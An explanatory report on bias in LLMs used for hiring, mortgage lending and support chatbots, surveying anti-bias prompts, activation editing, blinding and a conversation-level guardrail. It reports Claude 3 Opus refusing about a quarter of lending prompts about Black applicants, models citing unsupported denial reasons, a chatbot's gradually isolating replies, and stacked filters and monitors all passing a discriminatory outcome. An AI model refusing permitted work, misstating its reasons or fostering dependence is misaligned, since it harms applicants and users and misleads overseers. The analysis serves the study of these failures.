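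A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of those decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 favoured the white one, so the average gap was three points.

### Anti-bias instructions

The easiest guardrail to add is a sentence in the prompt, and early results were encouraging. Tamkin and colleagues gave Claude 2 short descriptions of people in 70 kinds of decision, such as job offers and loans. They measured the difference in the log odds of a "yes" between each group and a baseline of 60-year-old white men. Two instructions worked particularly well. In one, the researchers told the model that discrimination is illegal. In the other, they said that a technical quirk had left personal traits in the profile, and asked the model to decide as if the traits were not there. With either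 instruction, the average difference was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of approval to about 54%. The answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not closed the gap just by giving everybody the same answer.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test with real résumés and four instructions. With a plain prompt, no model had an average racial gap above about two percentage points. They then added details an employer might well include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose Black candidates than white candidates for interview when the company was Meta.

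| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder of the law | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Emphatic warning against favouring any group | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Long statement on equal opportunity | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

No instruction was best for every model. The short legal reminder produced the smallest gap for GPT-4o and the largest for Claude. Each figure comes from only 216 to 240 pairs, so differences of a few points may be chance. Still, an employer can't assume that an instruction that worked on one model will work on another.

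Meta's description includes passages about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour Black candidates, but the gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted them. A name has little chance to change the result when a model accepts nearly everyone, so a more likely explanation for part of the change is that the added details made the models more selective. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates with the plain prompt and 40% with the Meta details. The two models that still accepted about 80% had average gaps of only two to four points.

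Every test included one of the four instructions, so the results show that large gaps can persist despite an instruction, but not how large the gaps would have been without one.

Asking for a brief explanation before the decision removed most of the gap, but not when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect bias. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the model's written reasoning mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work would transfer, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government.

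Other studies also found that instructions have weak or inconsistent effects. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female first names. The models scored résumés with female names 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore the name and gender reduced the standardised gap by about a quarter for GPT-4o and by about half for DeepSeek-V3, but the gap grew for Llama 3.3. Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction made no meaningful difference overall. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced the differences between men and women.

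### Editing the model's activations

An instruction asks the model to ignore a trait, while an internal edit tries to remove the trait from the information the model uses. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Traits such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, so that activations for male and female names tend to lie at different points along it. Karvonen and Marks moved all activations to the same point along that direction. For each layer, the procedure has four steps:

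1. Run the model on artificial texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and calculate each group's average activation, *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub>.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the list to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups, *b* = ½(*r*<sub>+</sub>·*u* + *r*<sub>−</sub>·*u*), where the dot product measures how far an activation extends along *u*.
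4. While the model reads a real application, replace every activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the average position along *u* is 4 for white applicants and 2 for Black applicants, so the midpoint *b* is 3. The edit subtracts 1.5 from an activation at 4.5 and adds 1.2 to one at 1.8, so both end up at 3. Everything at right angles to *u* stays the same. The full method corrects for race and gender together. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged some models.

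The table shows the effect on four open models with the Meta details. The four instructions stayed in the prompt, and the results are averaged over them. A positive gap favours Black candidates and a negative one favours white candidates.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% |
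| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |

These reductions are much larger and more consistent than any from the instructions alone. The edit also worked on a cue absent from the artificial texts. When résumés had no name but mentioned a college alumni group, Mistral favoured those naming a historically Black college over those naming a mainly white one by 7.6 points on average. After the edit, it favoured the mainly white college by about one point.

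Karvonen and Marks report that the edit always brought bias below 2.5%, but this is true only of averages over the four instructions. An employer would use just one instruction, and averaging lets gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. The largest gap remaining under any single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women, though small samples may explain some of it.

The edit can also change how many people get an interview. It raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate by 13.5 percentage points, so an employer would have to adjust the model's standard again. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, while the other models lost about one point or less. The edit requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of closed services such as GPT-4o don't have. It also covers only the directions that someone has looked for. Karvonen and Marks compared Black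 candidates with white candidates and men with women, so their results don't show whether a similar edit would remove the disability penalty.

### Removing names from applications

Employers that can't edit a model can still change its input. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter to replace each name with a placeholder, and nearly all of the gender gap disappeared. This was almost inevitable because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the first name, so the filter made them identical. The result therefore doesn't show whether other parts of a real application would reveal gender.

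GPT-4o also refused to assess 42% of the filtered applications, which Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute to a conflict between the filter and GPT-4o's own safety filter. The employer would have to test the two together before relying on either.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested blinding on real applications. They obtained the résumés and video interviews of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, transcribed the interviews and asked GPT-3.5 to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender had little effect on the differences between groups' selection rates. Models could still infer both traits accurately from what remained.

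These differences are hard to interpret, however. Gaebler and colleagues calculated adverse impact ratios, the measure behind the four-fifths rule. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants when only a score of 5 counted as selection, but worse when a 4 was enough. When a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary from the Wharton business school, where one of the researchers works, calls the ratios too imprecise for strong conclusions.

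About 80 of the applicants were Hispanic and 310 were white, and 23% of all applicants received a 5. Even if both groups had that same chance of a 5, a rough calculation puts the measured ratio of their rates between about 0.64 and 1.57 in 95% of samples. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the ratio still couldn't separate bias in the model from differences in the applicants' qualifications.

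Gaebler and colleagues ran paired tests with eight versions of each application. Most of the models they tested rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and white applicants. Instructing GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidance on discrimination did not remove this pattern.

### Wording that survives blinding

The way an applicant speaks can also suggest their gender or background. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), seven models scored interview answers with the same content in two styles, one direct and one hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". The hedged answers averaged 2.61, about 20% lower than the direct ones, which averaged 3.28. A filter that removes names would not remove this penalty.

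Whether the penalty for hedging harms women in particular is less clear. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. If the hedged answers in the experiment contained 40 hedges per 1,000 words and the penalty is proportional to their number, this difference would lower the average woman's score by only about 0.03 points relative to the average man's. The penalty may matter more for individuals who hedge a lot, or for groups whose speech differs more from the style the models rate highly.

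The employer's wording of a job advert can also influence scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate whose gender or race the prompt stated. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. On this scale, 0 means neither set of scores tends to be higher, and 1 means the two sets do not overlap.

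The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. Karvonen and Marks found advantages for women and Black candidates with every company description they tried, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results suggest that a differently worded advert could put these groups at a disadvantage, at least with small models. Their evidence on race is easier to interpret because the two versions of each advert had the same job title. In the main gender comparison, the titles changed along with the wording, from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", for example, so the models may have reacted to stereotypes about the jobs themselves.

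Blinding should help more with adverts than with hedging. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the stated trait was the main cause of the gaps, so an advert does much less damage if the model doesn't know the candidate's race or gender. The employer can also rewrite its advert without changing the applications.

### Evidence from real employers

None of these studies compares an employer's actual hires with and without a guardrail. The Texas applications were real, but as far as Gaebler and colleagues know, the district doesn't use algorithms to assess applicants. Experiments on models also leave out recruiters, who may follow or ignore the scores.

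An employer could fill this gap by randomly assigning vacancies to screening with or without the guardrail, but the trial would have to be large. Suppose about half of applicants get an interview and the guardrail removes a difference of three percentage points between two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the employer would need about 8,700 applicants from each group under each condition, or roughly 35,000 in total. Running past applications through the employer's own prompt both with and without the guardrail would require far fewer, and would at least show whether the guardrail changes the model's recommendations.

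### Whether an advantage for a disadvantaged group is a harm

Most of the recent models in these studies favour women and Black candidates, and people disagree about whether a guardrail should remove that advantage. Gao and colleagues argue that it should, because a screener that favours either group doesn't treat applicants equally. A man whom a model rejects because of his name has suffered disparate treatment, even though other employers favour men. Wharton's summary warns that the pattern may come from overcorrection during training.

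Tamkin and colleagues leave the question open and point to long-running debates about affirmative action and compensatory justice. The case for keeping the advantage rests on outcomes across the whole labour market instead of a single decision. If human employers give Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and models give them 9% more, then a Black applicant who sends half of their applications to each would still receive about 12% fewer responses than an equally qualified white applicant. Making the models neutral would increase that shortfall to 16%.

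This argument is stronger for race than for gender, because human employers already respond slightly more positively to women than to men on average. It could still apply in some places, such as Japan, where Hoffstedde and colleagues note that women hold only about 11% of managerial posts.

Even for race, the argument supports a deliberate policy better than a model's default behaviour. An employer wanting to compensate for discrimination elsewhere would need to choose the size of the advantage and defend that choice. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, incidental differences in wording changed the size. Mistral's preference for Black candidates ranged from 4 to 15 points, depending on which anti-bias instruction it received.

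Disability doesn't raise the same dispute, because the models that penalise disabled candidates add to a disadvantage those candidates already face. But equal treatment may not be enough to remove that disadvantage. Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled people as well as not discriminate against them. A model that followed an instruction to ignore disability might mark an applicant down for a two-year employment gap, even if the applicant had explained that it was due to illness.

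## Lending: what fairness instructions do to loan decisions and stated reasons

American lenders must give refused borrowers the main reasons for the decision, whereas employers can usually reject applicants without explanation. A fairness instruction in a lending prompt can therefore change the stated reasons as well as the decision. In one experiment on mortgage applications, a fairness instruction halved a model's gap in refusals but also led it to cite credit history as a reason for refusal more often in minority neighbourhoods.

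### How a mortgage decision is made and recorded

A mortgage lender typically enters the applicant's income, debts, credit record and property details into an automated underwriting system, which doesn't receive the applicant's race. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that these systems approve minority applicants less often, and that these applicants tend to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to the property's value. Risk factors in the data explained most of the racial gap in lenders' denials, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of the remaining one to two percentage points.

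The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most mortgage lenders to report the loan applications they receive to the government. A public HMDA record includes the loan amount, income, decision and census tract (a small statistical neighbourhood), but no credit score. For a denial, the lender also reports one or more of nine standard reasons, such as "debt-to-income ratio", "collateral" or "other". In 2023, lenders denied conventional home purchase loans to 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden in the Reasons*).

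The refused applicant receives a separate statement under Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity. The statement must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The regulation treats "You did not meet our internal standards" as insufficient. That reason gives the applicant nothing to fix or dispute, unlike "Your debts are too high for your income."

Lenders now use AI at every stage from intake and underwriting to pricing and quality control, according to Palfreyman (2026), in *Fannie, Freddie AI Rules Raise Stakes For Mortgage Lenders*. Much of this is older machine learning. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, say that financial institutions don't normally let a language model make the lending decision, but that a model that only summarises a file or flags a risk can still influence the person who decides. Experiments in which a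 language model acts as the underwriter are therefore more like stress tests than simulations of current practice.

### An instruction that worked on stated race

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. Each version stated that the applicant was Black or white and gave a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

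The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and quoted them interest rates 0.35 points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect on approval. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 0.47 points, which would add about $35,000 in interest to an average loan over 30 years.

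Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models from 2023 and 2024: two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, and two sizes of Llama 3. All seven gave Black applicants higher rates. Approval gaps varied much more, from 32 points for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to none for GPT-4.

Claude 3 Opus answered almost every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts. Many of the refusals included an objection to using race in a lending decision. A safeguard meant to protect Black applicants would therefore have forced a lender relying on the model to process about a quarter of them some other way.

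To reduce bias, Bowen and colleagues placed one sentence before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision." They also tried an instruction to comply with fair lending law. The table shows the gaps for GPT-4 Turbo in percentage points.

| Instruction | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| "Use no bias" | About 0 | 0.14 |
| Comply with the law | About 2.5 | About 0.25 |

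The plain sentence lowered the average rate by 0.11 points for white applicants and 0.32 points for Black applicants, so the gap narrowed without raising either group's average rate. This is strong evidence that an instruction can work, at least for one model and one openly stated trait. Bowen and colleagues presented the same main results in January 2026, so the finding still concerns a model from early 2024.

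Leaving race out of the prompt may work better still. In a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores, GPT-4 Turbo gave Black borrowers rates 0.43 points higher than white borrowers with similar credit when the prompt included their race. When the prompt left race out, the difference was 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But that prompt contained little besides financial figures, whereas a real file also has a name and an address.

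Those details can affect the result. When Bowen and colleagues replaced stated race with distinctively Black or white names, the approval gap was 1.3 points and the rate gap 0.10 points. When they instead named the city in each state with the largest or smallest share of Black residents, the rate gap was 0.06 points and there was no clear approval gap. They didn't test the instruction on names or cities. The test of stated race used 12,000 prompts, but because the approval gap for names is so small, a test would need roughly 80,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting that an instruction had halved it.

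### The same application in a different neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues did test instructions on a proxy variable. They started with real home purchase loan applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas that lenders had denied in 2023. Each came from a census tract that was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. They then made a second version of each application, using the figures for a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level.

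This produced 8,373 pairs. Both versions in each pair had the same applicant income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They differed only in the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population. Four small open models judged both versions under four prompts, for 267,936 evaluations in all.

The baseline prompt had no fairness instruction. The "soft" prompt told the model to be unbiased and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The "explicit" prompt said that the neighbourhood's demographic composition must not influence the decision or the reasons. The "examiner" prompt told the model to act as a fair lending compliance examiner and said that any influence from neighbourhood demographics was illegal.

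With the baseline prompt, three of the four models denied the minority-tract version clearly more often. The largest gap in denial rates was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic tracts in New York. The table shows each model's average gap across the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
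|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Soft | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Explicit | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The explicit instruction more than halved Llama-3.1's gap but did little to reduce the gap in the finance-adapted version of Llama. The examiner role widened the gap in both Llama models, and the soft instruction widened Qwen's by more than half.

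The smaller changes in the table may be noise. The average gives every combination equal weight, even though one of them, Black tracts in California, has only 44 applications. Without that combination, Qwen's baseline gap would be about 3.5 points instead of 4.1. That difference is as large as the apparent effect of the explicit instruction on Qwen.

The prompts also contained no credit score, savings or employment history, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file. Cook and Kazinnik's results partly support this. Mistral quoted different rates to Black and white applicants in 51% of files that contained only a credit score, but in 23% of files with income, debts and other details. However, the average gap for Llama 3.1 70B grew from 0.13 to 0.32 points when they added those details.

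Agarwal and colleagues sent every prompt in one fixed chat format instead of the format each model had learned in training. That can make a model less responsive to the system message, where they put the fairness instructions. Their evidence that instructions fail is therefore weaker than their evidence that gaps exist. The study also does not show how larger models would behave or whether a human reviewer would correct the decisions.

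### How the disparity moved into the reasons

Agarwal and colleagues then compared the reasons in pairs where the model had denied both versions. Mistral had almost no gap in denials, but its reasons still differed between the two neighbourhoods. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the white-tract version. It cited "other" for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the white-tract versions.

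Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-3.1 cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 of the 15 combinations, although both versions had the same loan-to-value ratio. The finance model cited credit history more often in seven combinations, although the prompt contained no credit history.

Fairness instructions changed these patterns but did not remove them. The next table shows the number of combinations in which each model cited "other" significantly more often for minority tracts.

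| Model | Baseline | Soft | Explicit | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Total (of 60) | 20 | 35 | 15 | 29 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that anti-bias prompts increase the disparity in "other". Their figures support this for the soft and examiner prompts, but the explicit prompt reduced the total from 20 to 15. The counts are also a rough measure, because a combination can become significant just because it includes more pairs that the model denied twice.

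Qwen's change under the soft prompt is too large to dismiss in this way. For Black tracts in Illinois, the difference in how often it cited "other" as a reason grew from 15 to 26 points. Qwen also gave fewer reasons for the minority-tract versions, an average of 4.39 compared with 5.21. An audit that only counted reasons would therefore have found that Qwen favoured these versions, even though the applicants would have had less specific information about what to fix.

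The explicit instruction reduced Llama-3.1's gap in denials and removed its disparity in collateral, but the model began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of the 15 combinations. An employee who checked only the approval rates would have counted this as a success, even though the refused applicants would have received a reason that nothing in the file supported.

Human lenders also use "other" more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite. But they cite collateral less often for applicants of colour, while the models cited it more often for minority tracts, so the models don't seem to be simply copying lenders' habits.

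### Why an instruction can work on a stated trait and fail on a proxy

When a prompt includes the line "Race: Black", the model can follow an instruction to avoid bias by ignoring that line, which makes the Black and white versions of the application identical. A neighbourhood is harder to ignore because it also carries information that a lender might legitimately use, such as local property values. The instruction "Use no bias" doesn't specify which information about the neighbourhood to discard.

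That can't be the whole explanation, because both Llama models still showed large gaps when Agarwal and colleagues' explicit prompt named the forbidden information. The minority percentage was on its own line, so it was hardly a hidden proxy. A small model may follow such an instruction unreliably, or the instruction may make it give more weight to a line that would otherwise have had little effect.

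The two studies also differ in almost every other way. Bowen and colleagues used a much larger model, supplied credit scores, included approved applications and put the instruction directly before each question. Any of these differences could explain why their instruction worked better. Neither study isolated the effect of the proxy, which would require giving one model the same files with race either stated or implied, each with and without the instruction.

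Cook and Kazinnik replaced the applicant's stated race with a college, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, which is mostly white. Inside the Mistral model, the college name activated the same layers as an explicit statement of race. They argue that a fairness instruction may therefore hide bias without removing it, but their main experiments don't test such an instruction.

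Instead, Cook and Kazinnik edited the models' internal activity, which reduced the average gap in interest rates by about a third. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap fell from 0.32 to about 0.10 points with stated race and from 0.16 to 0.07 with the college. But they applied each edit only to the Black applicants' files or only to the white applicants' files, whichever brought the two closer together. A lender using this method would have to know each applicant's race and choose which version of the model to run based on it. The edit Karvonen and Marks tested in hiring doesn't have this problem, because it treats every application the same way.

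### When every filter passes

Suppose the personal lender from the earlier sections buys a service that adds neighbourhood statistics to each file, and its model then behaves like Llama-3.1 under the explicit instruction. It receives 1,000 applications from mostly minority neighbourhoods and 1,000 with identical finances from mostly white ones. It refuses 456 of the first group and 400 of the second. Meanwhile, the lender's safeguards all work as designed:

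- The privacy filter removes every name.
- The input filter finds no hidden commands.
- The prompt tells the model to ignore the neighbourhood.
- The output filter finds no mention of ethnicity or neighbourhood in any letter.
- The program confirms that every refusal has a reason from the approved list.
- The action gate confirms that every file holds a credit report.

Fifty-six more people from minority neighbourhoods have been refused a loan, and no layer has flagged the problem. Even a monitor that applied the four-fifths rule would pass the result, because the approval rates are 54.4% and 60%, and their ratio of 0.91 is above the 0.8 threshold. A significance test would detect the gap (*z* is about 2.5), but only after the lender had made most of these decisions.

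A letter that gives "other" as the reason also gives a validator nothing to check. If "other" were not on the approved list, the model might give a false reason instead, but a validator could at least flag it or the applicant could dispute it.

In this case, the lender has the simpler option of using ordinary code to delete the two neighbourhood fields every time, before the model reads the file. The address and other clues to the neighbourhood may remain. In tests of decisions that included loan approvals, Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) found that most models slightly favoured women, and that removing the gender field reduced this advantage but didn't end it, probably because the names remained.

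### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders that use conventional scoring models can also look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts repayment about as well but produces a smaller gap between groups. The lender trains many versions with different variables and settings, and compares their accuracy and approval rates. The lender needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity for this comparison, but the chosen model doesn't use ethnicity to make decisions.

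For example, one version might be 90.0% accurate and approve 60% of group A and 45% of group B. Another, without a variable for time at the current address, might be 89.8% accurate and approve 58% and 50%. The second makes 20 more errors per 10,000 applicants but cuts the gap in approval rates by almost half. Someone has to decide whether the smaller gap justifies the extra errors. A law firm that monitored the online lending platform Upstart ended its work in 2024 still disagreeing with the company about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

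The search also requires a sensible measure of discrimination. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that an online platform issued in 2019 without human involvement, and compared the profit from each group's loans. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns, and a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much.

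Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The platform had aimed for relatively high returns from Black borrowers and men, so its targets don't explain these gaps. Coots and colleagues trace the differences partly to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. The platform therefore undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women, even though its model was never given race or gender.

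The study shows that adding race and gender to the model would correct these errors, but fair lending law forbids it. The evidence comes from one platform, which had to infer race and gender from names and addresses. The loans also ran for three years from 2019, so borrowers repaid them during the pandemic, when default patterns may have been unusual. Still, the result suggests that lenders shouldn't be judged by approval rates or interest rates alone, because the group with the higher rates isn't necessarily the one the model overcharges.

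### What lenders have to document

Mortgage lenders now face AI-specific rules from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy a large share of American mortgages. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) set out a governance framework that took effect on 3 March 2026. Fannie Mae's framework, published in April, took effect on 6 August.

Fannie Mae requires lenders to have transparent policies on AI, communicate them to the right staff and manage the risks, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae issues AI and machine learning governance framework* (2026). These requirements also cover AI that vendors and subcontractors run, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026). Freddie Mac also requires lenders to adopt specific operational controls, meet audit standards and indemnify Freddie Mac, according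 to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*.

Agarwal and colleagues say that both frameworks focus mainly on monitoring outcomes. A lender could therefore comply and still fail to notice that its model gives "other" as a reason much more often in some neighbourhoods. Neither framework covers the personal lender's van loans, because they aren't mortgages.

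Enforcement has also reached student lending. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the lender Earnest. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and had automatically rejected some applicants under a fixed rule based on immigration status. Ordinary code can apply such a rule without error and still cause harm, so preventing the harm requires changing the rule.

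## Care, therapy and teaching: harm that builds up over a conversation

A lending decision usually ends the exchange, but a tutor or a support line replies to the same person many times. Each reply affects what the person says and does next, so a series of replies can do harm even if each one would pass inspection.

Suppose a woman who can't sleep after a break-up starts writing to a support chatbot. On the first night it tells her it makes sense to feel hurt. A few nights later she complains that her sister keeps telling her to move on, and it replies that some people find it hard to listen. The next week she asks whether to cancel dinner with friends, and it says there is nothing wrong with resting when she needs to. When she writes that this is the only place she can talk, it thanks her for her trust. A counsellor could defend each of these replies, but a month later she has stopped phoning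 her sister and writes to the chatbot until two in the morning.

A guard model that checks one message at a time would probably find nothing to block. Giving it the whole transcript would help only if its policy covered the combined effect of the messages, for example by limiting how often the chatbot may side with the user against family and friends.

### How conversations drift

Models can also change their behaviour during a conversation even when their instructions stay the same. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) had three volunteers hold 150 text conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2, 50 with each model. The researchers prompted each model to be a friendly companion who makes small talk. Two assistants then rated every response without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

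With each response, the models became wordier, more specific and less coherent, by about 0.1 points on each five-point scale. Conversations averaged ten responses, so each score shifted by almost a full point by the end.

Most of this drift is tiresome but harmless. In one conversation about stress at work, though, the model sympathised and asked what else was adding to the stress. The volunteer felt that the model was "leading the conversation down a rabbit hole" and intensifying whatever feelings they expressed. This is one remark about a model that is now several generations old, but it describes a plausible way for sympathetic replies to make someone feel worse.

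### The conversation as a controlled system

In their 2026 paper on guardrails, Ramnauth and colleagues propose treating a conversation the way engineers treat a moving robot, as a system that passes from one state to the next. They use four main concepts:

- The state *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is everything at step *t* that matters for what happens next, such as the messages so far and any records the system keeps.
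- The action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the system does, for example sending a reply, using a tool or changing the activity.
- The safe set *S*<sub>safe</sub> contains the states that the policy accepts.
- Forward invariance means that a conversation that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

The next state depends on the current state, the action and something unpredictable, ξ<sub>*t*</sub>, which includes the user's reaction:

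*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, ξ<sub>*t*</sub>).

An action is admissible if it leads to a safe state whatever the reaction, within a set Ξ of reactions that the designer considers possible:

*A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) = {*a* : *f*(*s*, *a*, ξ) ∈ *S*<sub>safe</sub> for every ξ in Ξ}.

The same action can be acceptable in one situation and not in another. Ramnauth (2025), in *Designing, Developing, & Deploying Social Robots for Therapy*, gives the example of a care robot that knows where the car keys are. Telling the owner is normally helpful, but it could be dangerous if the owner has dementia and might try to drive.

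Forward invariance follows if every safe state has at least one admissible action and the guardrail allows only admissible actions. Each action then leads to a safe state, which again has an admissible action, for as long as the conversation lasts.

Suppose, for example, that a tutor may give at most three blunt corrections ("Wrong, try again") in any five consecutive replies. If three of its last four replies were blunt, a fourth would break the rule, so only a gentler reply is admissible. A gentler reply never breaks the rule, whatever the pupil says, so the tutor always has an admissible action. If the program can tell which replies are blunt, this guarantee is as strong as the one for a monitor that blocks listed actions.

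But the rule is only a stand-in for what the school wants, which is that pupils don't lose heart. If the safe set is defined by how the pupil feels, requiring safety for every ξ can leave the tutor with no admissible action, because a pupil who has just quarrelled with a parent may lose heart whatever the tutor says. The designer can leave such reactions out of Ξ, but then the guarantee doesn't cover them. Or the designer can define safety by the tutor's conduct alone, which makes a guarantee possible but doesn't ensure that the pupil won't lose heart.

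### Detecting a violation and preventing one

A classifier can detect that a tutor has become too harsh, but preventing the violation also requires a rule for what to do before the harsh reply reaches the pupil, such as replacing it with a gentler one. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that most existing guardrails only detect violations, often after the conversation has become unsafe.

Many ordinary output filters also hold back a draft before anyone reads it. The more important difference is that a filter usually assesses only the draft's content, while the proposed guardrail also takes account of the conversation so far and how it may develop. The guardrail can still prevent only the harm it detects, so it can't replace a harsh reply that its classifier has labelled gentle.

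### How the Grounded Observer works

Ramnauth and colleagues built a system on these principles, which they call the Grounded Observer. It handles each turn as follows:

1. A base model drafts a reply. The designers assume nothing about whether it will follow the rules.
2. Feature extractors turn the draft and the conversation so far into scores, such as the length of the draft or how frustrated the user seems. An extractor can be anything from a keyword list to another model.
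3. Rules, which the paper calls overlays, compare these scores with what the designers want. Each rule returns a description of the problem and a number for its size.
4. If every deviation is within that rule's tolerance, the reply goes out. The observer may still advise the base model to do better next time.
5. If a deviation is too large, the base model receives an explanation and writes a new draft, up to a fixed number of attempts.
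6. If no draft is acceptable, the system can use a fallback, meaning a reply or action that the designers prepared in advance.

In symbols, if the base model gives action *a* the probability π(*a* | *s*), the observer changes the probabilities to

π<sup>*O*</sup>(*a* | *s*) ∝ π(*a* | *s*) × 1{*a* is admissible},

where the last factor is 1 for actions that the observer accepts and 0 for all others. Constrained decoding does the same to single tokens, whereas the observer does it to whole replies.

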